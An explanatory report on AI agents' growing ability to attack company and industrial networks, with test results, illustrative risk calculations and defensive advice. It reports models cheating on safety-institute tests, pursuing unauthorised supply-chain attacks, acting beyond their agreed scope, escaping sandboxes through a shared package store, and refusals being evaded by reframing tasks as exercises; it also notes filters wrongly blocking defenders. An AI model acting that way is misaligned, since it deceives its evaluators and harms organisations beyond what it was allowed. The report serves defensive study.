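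As with XBOW's long attacks, small gains in reliability at each step make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. If every step were equally hard, an agent that completes all 32 in 30% of its attempts would complete each step about 96.3% of the time. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts would complete each step about 99.3% of the time, failing about one fifth as often.

AISI's shorter tests show a similar trend. The institute estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. They came close to the limit of what the tests could measure, because the longest task takes a person 12 hours and Mythos Preview solved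 all six of the longest tasks every time.

Cheating may make models look more capable in these tests than they are. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of AISI's cyber test runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Token limits have the opposite effect, and AISI expects that models would get further with higher limits.

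### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower is the closest of these tests to an attack on a power station or waterworks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The agent has to get through ordinary computers before it reaches the control equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck on those computers in April, so its failure is almost no evidence of how well it can attack control equipment.

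A month later, a newer version of the same model completed the whole range in three of ten attempts, and as of July no other model had done so. Opus 5 did better than Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, but on Cooling Tower it captured at most three of the five flags that mark an agent's progress. AISI drew "no strong conclusion" about how well Opus 5 could attack industrial systems on its own.

The industrial range seems to be harder step by step. The newer Mythos Preview completed 32 steps in 60% of its attempts on the corporate range and seven steps in 30% of its attempts on the industrial one. If the steps within each range were equally hard, it failed at about 1.6% of the corporate steps and 16% of the industrial ones. The tenfold difference is only a rough guide because the steps may differ in size. It may arise because training data covers office computers far more than control equipment,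 but AISI hasn't tested that explanation.

Three successes are still enough to show that an agent can sometimes attack simulated industrial systems, but they don't show how much harder a real plant would be. A simulation must include a route to its goal, or nobody could solve it, but a well-run waterworks may have no usable route from the office network to the pumps.

### Networks that nobody defends

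On AISI's cyber ranges, software records signs of the agent's activity, but no one reads them or responds during the attack, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. The agent also starts inside the network, so the test does not cover choosing a target or breaking in. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small company networks with weak security where the attacker already has access.

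A rough calculation illustrates how much defenders could reduce an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent would complete 80% of its attempts without interference, but defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing it and shutting it out at each of the 32 steps. Its chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed is 0.95^32, or 19%, so its overall success rate falls to about 15%. With a 1% chance of detection at each step, the success rate is 58%. These chances are invented, and a real agent could become more cautious once it met resistance. Defenders also have to act in time. At Hugging Face, the agents kept some access from Saturday afternoon until Monday.

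AISI's newer range, Doing Life, adds antivirus software on every machine, switches off outdated protocols and requires cryptographic signatures on network traffic. In July, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5, but on average it completed fewer steps than they did. Zorz later reported that two OpenAI models had compromised AISI's hardened company network, which is almost certainly this range. Basic hardening therefore delayed the best models by only a few months. But as AISI described it in July, the range still had no people responding to the attack.

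CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular, comes closer to a defended network. Its monitoring reacts to the attacker, and its simulated employees vary in their awareness of security. On nine of its challenges, Anthropic measured average success rates of 33.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 47.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 27% for an earlier model. The companies may have used different sets of challenges, so the Claude and GPT figures aren't strictly comparable. They still suggest that automated defences stop many attacks by current agents, but that the share they stop is falling.

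### Could a swarm strike many operators at once?

A power cut in one town is a local problem because neighbouring towns can send repair crews and water tankers. The greater fear is that hundreds of agents could attack many operators at once. Part of this has already happened. According to The Hacker News, Italy's national response team observed campaigns in which agents working in parallel broke into many systems within a few hours. Some of the British incidents caused downtime on internet-facing services.

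The cost of running the models is no longer much of an obstacle. At the prices AISI gives, one full-length attempted attack on each of 1,000 operators would cost about $85,000 with Opus 4.6, or $46,000 with the downloadable GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones but then stalled. AISI found that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. If that gap had held, a downloadable model comparable to Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, but AISI warned that its results were not a forecast of this.

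Separately owned operators are also linked, because they buy the same controllers and remote-access software, and one maintenance contractor may be able to log in to dozens of plants. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide within hours. Power and water supplies largely kept running, but the accident showed how quickly one supplier's software can disable machines at thousands of organisations.

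Suppose, with invented figures, that agents attack 100 water companies separately. They get into 30 office networks, cross into the control system from 5% of those, and stop the water for a day at 10% of the control systems they reach. On average they would cut off the water at 0.15 companies, so most campaigns would stop none. If all 100 companies let the same contractor log in to their control systems, attackers who took over the contractor's access could reach every plant without going through the office networks. At the same 10%, they would cut off the water at ten companies on average. A shared contractor is therefore far more useful to an attacker than a faster way of breaking into office networks.

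AI agents already attempt supply-chain attacks, sometimes without instructions. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In October the institute examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack during its own testing. Neither case involved industrial equipment.

The 10% in the example stands for the steps after an intruder reaches the controls, where agents probably still need the most help. Two waterworks with identical controllers can have different pumps, pipes and safety settings. An intruder who changes settings at random may only trigger a safe shutdown. Causing lasting damage takes knowledge of the particular plant, and usually some practice on similar equipment. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a report from Georgetown University's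 research centre CSET that predates today's agents, argued that machine learning would help advanced attackers of industrial systems fail less often but would do little for less sophisticated ones. Machine learning could also generate false sensor readings that cause a plant to damage itself, but that requires data from the plant's own network.

That argument is weaker now than when CSET made it. An agent that gets into an engineering office's computers can read thousands of pages of manuals and drawings in an afternoon. Experts used to be scarce partly because that reading took so long. The agent can't learn from those files whether the drawings are up to date, or whether someone fitted a manual valve last year. It also can't reach a controller with no network connection unless a person carries malware to it.

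In December 2015, human hackers carried out a coordinated attack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors within about half an hour, cutting off power to some 225,000 customers. They had spent months inside the companies' networks. Staff restored power within about six hours by driving to substations and closing breakers by hand. AI agents could do much of this preparation, and could do it at 30 companies as easily as at three. They could do little to stop staff from restoring power by hand, but a company that has automated its substations and cut its field crews would take longer to recover.

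Experts differ over how soon this will matter. The Hacker News reports that Raphael Reischuk, a co-founder of the Swiss National Test Institute for Cybersecurity, thinks companies underestimate the risk and that a bigger wave is coming. Developers' ratings of their own models also differ. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra able to find and exploit unknown flaws in several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two risk tiers, for models that still depend on people to complete large-scale operations, but said it was getting closer to the upper tier. The two companies used different rules, and being able to break into well-protected computers doesn't necessarily mean being able to predict how a treatment plant will behave.

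On this evidence, simultaneous intrusions into many operators' office networks are likely, but agents working alone are unlikely to cause simultaneous power cuts, at least for now. A skilled state group that uses agents for repetitive work is a more realistic danger than either a criminal with a downloaded tool or a group of agents acting alone. Even intrusions that never reached plant equipment could do harm, because few specialists know how to investigate an intrusion into a control system, and operators in the same country would call many of the same ones. If 40 operators found intruders in their office networks on one morning, most would have to decide without expert help whether it was safe to keep their plants running, and some might shut down as Colonial Pipeline did.

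## Defending organisations and restricting the strongest models

The AI agents that broke into companies and public bodies in late 2026 mostly exploited weaknesses the victims could have fixed beforehand. The British NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, therefore recommends measures that security staff have known for years. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, calls the flaws "low sophistication and well understood", but warns that organisations without strong discipline may not cope with the number of attacks. AI companies can also reduce the danger by limiting who can use their strongest models.

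### Four weaknesses and their remedies

*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) lists the weaknesses that the NCSC named. This table pairs each with an example at the furniture maker and a standard remedy:

| Weakness | Example | Remedy | Stage it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials in published code | A developer uploads a file containing the shop's database password | Cancel the password and scan new code for secrets | First access, lateral movement |
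| Misconfigured infrastructure | A setup file gives every new server access to the backups | Check setup files before use and remove unneeded rights | Higher privileges, lateral movement |
| Default passwords or no login | The security cameras still have their factory password | Change it and require a second proof of identity | First access |
| Weak interfaces between programs | The shop's order service shows any order to any customer | Check on each request that the customer owns the order | Theft of data |

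If a developer publishes a password in a code repository, the owner has to cancel it, because deleting it usually leaves a copy in the file history, where an agent can find it in minutes. Short-lived credentials make such mistakes less serious. If a backup service gets a new credential each night and it expires after an hour, a copy in an old file is useless by morning. The Hugging Face credentials that an agent found in a public dataset were useful only because they still worked. Expiry gives much less protection against an agent already on the server, which can use a new credential within seconds.

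The second weakness often comes from infrastructure-as-code, files that describe a company's servers and permissions so that software can set them up automatically. An error in one of these files can affect hundreds of servers, though correcting the file can also repair them all.

The NCSC also advises limiting how many requests each account, access token and logged-in session may send. Limiting requests only by internet address would be weak, since Perplexity's attacker used about 290. If the attacker's 13-minute burst of 48,000 requests had come from 40 accounts, each limited to ten requests a minute, it would have taken two hours.

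The surest way for an organisation to protect a system it no longer needs is to take it offline. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes the case for "defensive minimalism" made by Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so a small firm's forgotten test site attracted little more than automatic scans. Cheap agents can now examine that site closely, along with the firm's old interfaces and archived web pages. Taking the site offline also protects the firm from flaws in it that nobody has found yet. New Zealand's NCSC likewise recommends exposing fewer systems to the internet as one of the most effective ways to reduce attacks.

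### Controls that fail independently

The US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to numerous attacks that used AI agents against government bodies and critical infrastructure. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) recommends several layers of defence, including logins that a fake website can't capture, accounts with the fewest possible rights and barriers between parts of a network. Otto (2026) reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that agents in Italy used compromised machines to reach systems with no direct internet connection. Barriers within a network can prevent this.

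Layers work best if they don't share a weakness. Suppose an intruder has to get past three controls, each of which fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail 0.8% of the time (0.2^3). But if there is also a 5% chance that the intruder has an administrator's password that switches off all three, the chance of getting through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 5.8%

A fourth control under the same password would reduce this only to 5.2%. Giving each control its own administrator would help more. If the intruder has an independent 5% chance of holding each password, each control fails 24% of the time, and the chance of getting through all three is 1.4% (0.24^3). OpenAI's sandboxes had a shared weakness of this kind, because the agents escaped through a package store that the sandboxes had in common. CISA's advice to store logs on a separate, protected platform follows the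 same principle, since an intruder who takes over a server then can't erase the evidence.

### Installing a patch in 14 days or two

Suppose a software maker publishes a patch on day 0 and attackers have a working exploit on day 1. A company that installs the patch on day 14 is exposed for 13 days, and one that installs it on day 2 is exposed for one day. The table also includes a company that takes 43 days to install the patch and an exploit that takes ten days to write. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, a 5% chance of a break-in on each exposed day.

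| Patch installed on | Days exposed, exploit on day 10 | Days exposed, exploit on day 1 | Chance of a break-in, exploit on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| Day 14 | 4 | 13 | 49% |
| Day 43 | 33 | 42 | 88% |

Taking two weeks to patch was tolerable when exploits took ten days to write, because it left systems exposed for four days. An exploit written in one day raises that to 13. Heaton (2026), a technology consultant, reports in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* that the median time to patch in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches was 43 days, up from 32. He also cites an estimate by the security company Checkmarx that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two. Checkmarx sells security tools, and the two medians may cover quite different kinds of flaw. But the PaperCut case shows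 that one day can be enough to write an exploit.

KBY Technologies reports that by December 2026 the NCSC was asking for patches on internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". A company that patched this quickly would not be exposed in the example, but patching can't protect against a zero-day until a patch exists.

Fast patching is also risky, because a faulty update can stop a business as effectively as an attack can. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) mentions recent American outages that seem to have resulted partly from widespread patching of flaws found by AI. Companies can reduce this risk by installing a patch on a few machines first, but that takes time.

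Organisations can also patch the most dangerous flaws first. In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to defer the rest. Since attackers use only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a company with 1,000 flaws in its software might expect attacks on 14 of them, but it is difficult to know which 14. A list of flaws already under attack is accurate but comes late if an exploit takes only a day to write, so a company should probably also prioritise any serious flaw that outsiders can reach.

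Some systems can't be patched quickly, such as a waterworks controller that has to wait for a planned shutdown. CISA advises removing such a system or protecting it by other means. The operator can put it behind a separate login, switch off the vulnerable function, or allow connections only from the few machines that need them. If a separate login reduces the daily chance of a break-in from 5% to 0.5%, the total risk over 13 days of exposure is 6%, about the same as patching on day 2. An internet-facing system that staff can't scan, patch or monitor should go offline, and the NCSC advises assuming that intruders may already be in it. On 30 November, Canada's government warned that it might temporarily take some public services offline to install patches.

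### Detecting and stopping an attack in minutes

Defenders often recognise attackers by the tools they leave behind. Analysts told Johnson that this is becoming harder because attackers increasingly build new software for each target. The software's behaviour is a more lasting clue.

At the furniture maker, the backup service logs in to the file server every night, so a login alone is no cause for alarm. But a login from the web server at three in the afternoon, followed by a search of the accounts department's files and a large upload to an unfamiliar address, should trigger an alert. That sequence rarely has an innocent explanation, even though each event might. The NCSC also suggests watching for rapid retries and unusual numbers of requests. CISA adds disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that doesn't fit a machine's normal work.

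Agents that try everything they find are easy to trap. A firm can leave a fake administrator password in a file that no employee has reason to open, and treat any attempt to use it as an intrusion. The password can show a defender that an agent has got in, as XBOW's canaries do for its testers. These methods may become less effective if attack tools start to prioritise stealth, which Martin reports the NCSC has warned could happen.

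Organisations may detect an attack quickly but respond too late to prevent theft. Roth says that "an alert can arrive in seconds", but deciding to switch off an important system can take an hour. Theft can follow within minutes of the first access. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent found and exploited a database flaw within 90 minutes, even though the attacker had given it little more than the target and a request to find a way in.

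CISA wants organisations to name people who may carry out tested, preapproved steps during an attack. If the alarm takes one minute, the decision an hour and the disconnection five minutes, the intruder has 66 minutes, which advance approval cuts to about six. The best steps to approve in advance are easy to reverse. Suspending one account for 15 minutes after a false alarm is a nuisance, but shutting down an online shop loses orders.

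An AI agent could take these steps even faster, but the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server, whereas a company has to live with its own defending agent's mistakes. David Chismon, who co-wrote the guidance, doesn't think autonomous defence is mature enough to rely on yet.

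### Testing with one's own agents

Finding flaws is easier to hand to agents. Futurescot describes the NCSC's vision of "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain attacks. Testing more often finds mistakes sooner. If mistakes appear at random times and every test finds them, a new mistake goes undetected for an average of six months with yearly penetration tests and 12 hours with daily ones. Agents will miss some flaws, and staff will still have to repair the ones the agents find.

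A company that runs such agents takes on some of the risks it is trying to reduce. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, most participants with an agent tested systems outside the agreed scope. CIR Magazine's article *NCSC* describes a government-backed assessment in July that found agents had taken autonomous actions involving real people or organisations 19 times across ten test runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to compromise an open-source project to reach others through it. The attempt failed, and researchers found no evidence of real harm.

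The NCSC's interim advice is to enforce limits outside the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should block an agent's connections by default and allow only those it needs, because safeguards inside a model can fail. According to SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*, each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials, and people should be able to stop it immediately. DIGIT reports that the NCSC prefers a disconnected environment for the riskiest work, with all tools downloaded beforehand.

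That last option doesn't suit a test of a live website, because the agent has to reach the site. The main protection is then the list of permitted addresses. Companies should check everything on it, because an agent may use a permitted service to reach systems that aren't on the list. They should also protect the test results, since an up-to-date list of a company's weaknesses would save an intruder most of the reconnaissance.

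Staff need a plan in case an agent escapes. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices from NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency that cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

### Do better agents help attackers or defenders?

Defenders have the source code of their own software, can test it before release, and can protect every customer with one patch. Attackers usually have to work from outside, but they need only one opening, can look for it at thousands of organisations, and never have to wait for a maintenance window. They lose some of this advantage once inside, because an intrusion takes several steps and defenders may need to catch only one.

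A simple model shows why repair is so important to the outcome. Suppose attackers and defenders have equally good agents, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. Defenders repair a share f of the flaws they find before anyone can use them. The chance that a flaw is available to attackers is then

p × (1 − f × p)

For 100 flaws, the number available to attackers is:

| Chance that each side finds a flaw (p) | All found flaws repaired (f = 100%) | Half repaired (f = 50%) | 12% repaired (f = 12%) |
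|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 80 |

If defenders repair everything they find, better agents help attackers at first and defenders later, and defenders are worst off at p = 50%. If defenders repair half or less, every improvement in the agents helps attackers. The 12% in the last column is the share of reported open-source flaws for which Anthropic knew of a patch in November, so that column is plausible for software that volunteers maintain. Companies that repair their own products quickly are probably closer to the first column.

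The model treats all flaws as equally dangerous and leaves out new ones. It also assumes that attackers and defenders search independently. If both use the same language model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which makes it more important for defenders to search first.

The available data suggest that attackers are ahead for now. According to Heaton, about 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report began with an exploited flaw, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19-year history. The report came out in May, before the autumn's attacks, and doesn't establish that AI was the cause. In 2025 the NCSC forecast that AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on unpatched systems by 2027, and the attacks of late 2026 fit that forecast. Chismon expects attackers to benefit more than defenders, at least in the short term.

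Others are more optimistic about the longer term. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears the dry undergrowth. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, cites experts who think that established security controls can largely contain the threat. The NCSC agrees that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. But these measures protect customers only if companies apply them, and by Heaton's account organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be under attack.

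### Limiting access to the strongest models

If it matters who searches first, developers can help by giving defenders the best models before attackers get them. A test that AISI published on 1 December suggests what is at stake. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is separate from Doing Life and simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't plant a route through it.

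AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median cost of a successful run was $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to KBY Technologies. Nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, still called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks.

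AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with those safeguards on, and has a restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, for security work. Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos Preview, which it gave only to the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing. Both companies rely on some combination of vetting, monitoring and refusals.

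Vetting means checking a customer's identity and purpose before granting access. A provider can use it to distinguish a known testing company from an anonymous account, even if both would send the same requests. But thorough checks take staff time, and somebody may later steal an approved customer's credentials. If each of 200 approved organisations had an independent 1% chance a year of having its credentials stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 87%. Attackers want such credentials, and the one who attacked Perplexity was looking for access to two of the newest models.

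Developers can catch thieves and dishonest customers by monitoring for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 this way, though only after two weeks. Illegal resellers make monitoring harder because they can pass many buyers' requests through the same accounts. This hides the buyers from the developer and lets them move to another account after a ban.

The model itself or a separate filter can refuse individual requests, but it is rarely clear from a request who sent it or why. Suppose one in 1,000 requests for help with exploits comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 90% of attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 from attackers and about 50,000 from other people. Attackers can also try again or disguise their purpose. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said many of them only had to start a new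 session with an older model. Otto describes an attack tool in Italy whose built-in instructions present every hacking task to the model as an exercise.

### The value of a head start

Suppose that, in the model above, restrictions keep the attackers' chance of finding a flaw at 10% while the defenders' chance rises to 90%. If defenders repair everything they find, attackers are left with one usable flaw in 100. If defenders repair only 12% of what they find, attackers still have about nine, only slightly fewer than when both sides had weak agents. A head start therefore helps little without enough people to repair the flaws that agents find. This shortage has been the main problem with Project Glasswing.

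A restricted model's lead over other commercial models can also be short. By May, GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and by June XBOW was using GPT-5.5 commercially. So Anthropic's early partners had an advantage for perhaps two months. That was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but not for most volunteer maintainers to deal with their backlog.

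Restrictions leave out many of the organisations that most need help. A developer can vet Microsoft more easily than thousands of furniture makers, and fixing Windows protects more people. Small firms benefit indirectly when their suppliers repair shared software, but no supplier will find a password that a small firm's IT manager has reused, or a setup file that gives every server access to the backups. A small firm that can afford it may be able to hire a testing company with access to a restricted model. The basic checks don't need such a model, since cheap agents can already find most of the weaknesses the NCSC named.

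Filters can also hinder security work when they treat defenders as attackers, as they did when Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs. Advance vetting would solve this if it let investigators use a model with looser filters. An organisation that applies for vetting only after a break-in might wait days for a decision it needs within minutes.

Downloadable models limit this policy the most, because their makers can't withdraw them and users can remove their built-in refusals. An analyst at the security company Flashpoint, quoted by Otto, says criminals on Russian-language forums are looking for uncensored models and for tutors who can teach them to run the attack tools. The analyst expects hosted services to handle the models and tools for a fee, so criminals would need much less skill.

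Even so, limiting access is probably worth its drawbacks for models that can find unknown flaws or get through a hardened network. In the cases Anthropic described in 2026, intruders used its ordinary commercial models, not Mythos Preview. This is only modest evidence that the restrictions worked, because Anthropic chose which cases to publish and might not have noticed every misuse. Limiting access does much less to prevent attacks like the autumn's, because the NCSC attributes their low cost partly to "cheap, capable open models", which can already exploit a default password.

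The NCSC expects abilities like those in the Zero Energy test to reach downloadable models during 2027, because such models trail the best ones by an estimated four to six months. At the median patching time of 43 days, a typical organisation could complete three or four rounds of patches in those four to six months, but an operator that can restart its controllers only once a year may not complete one.
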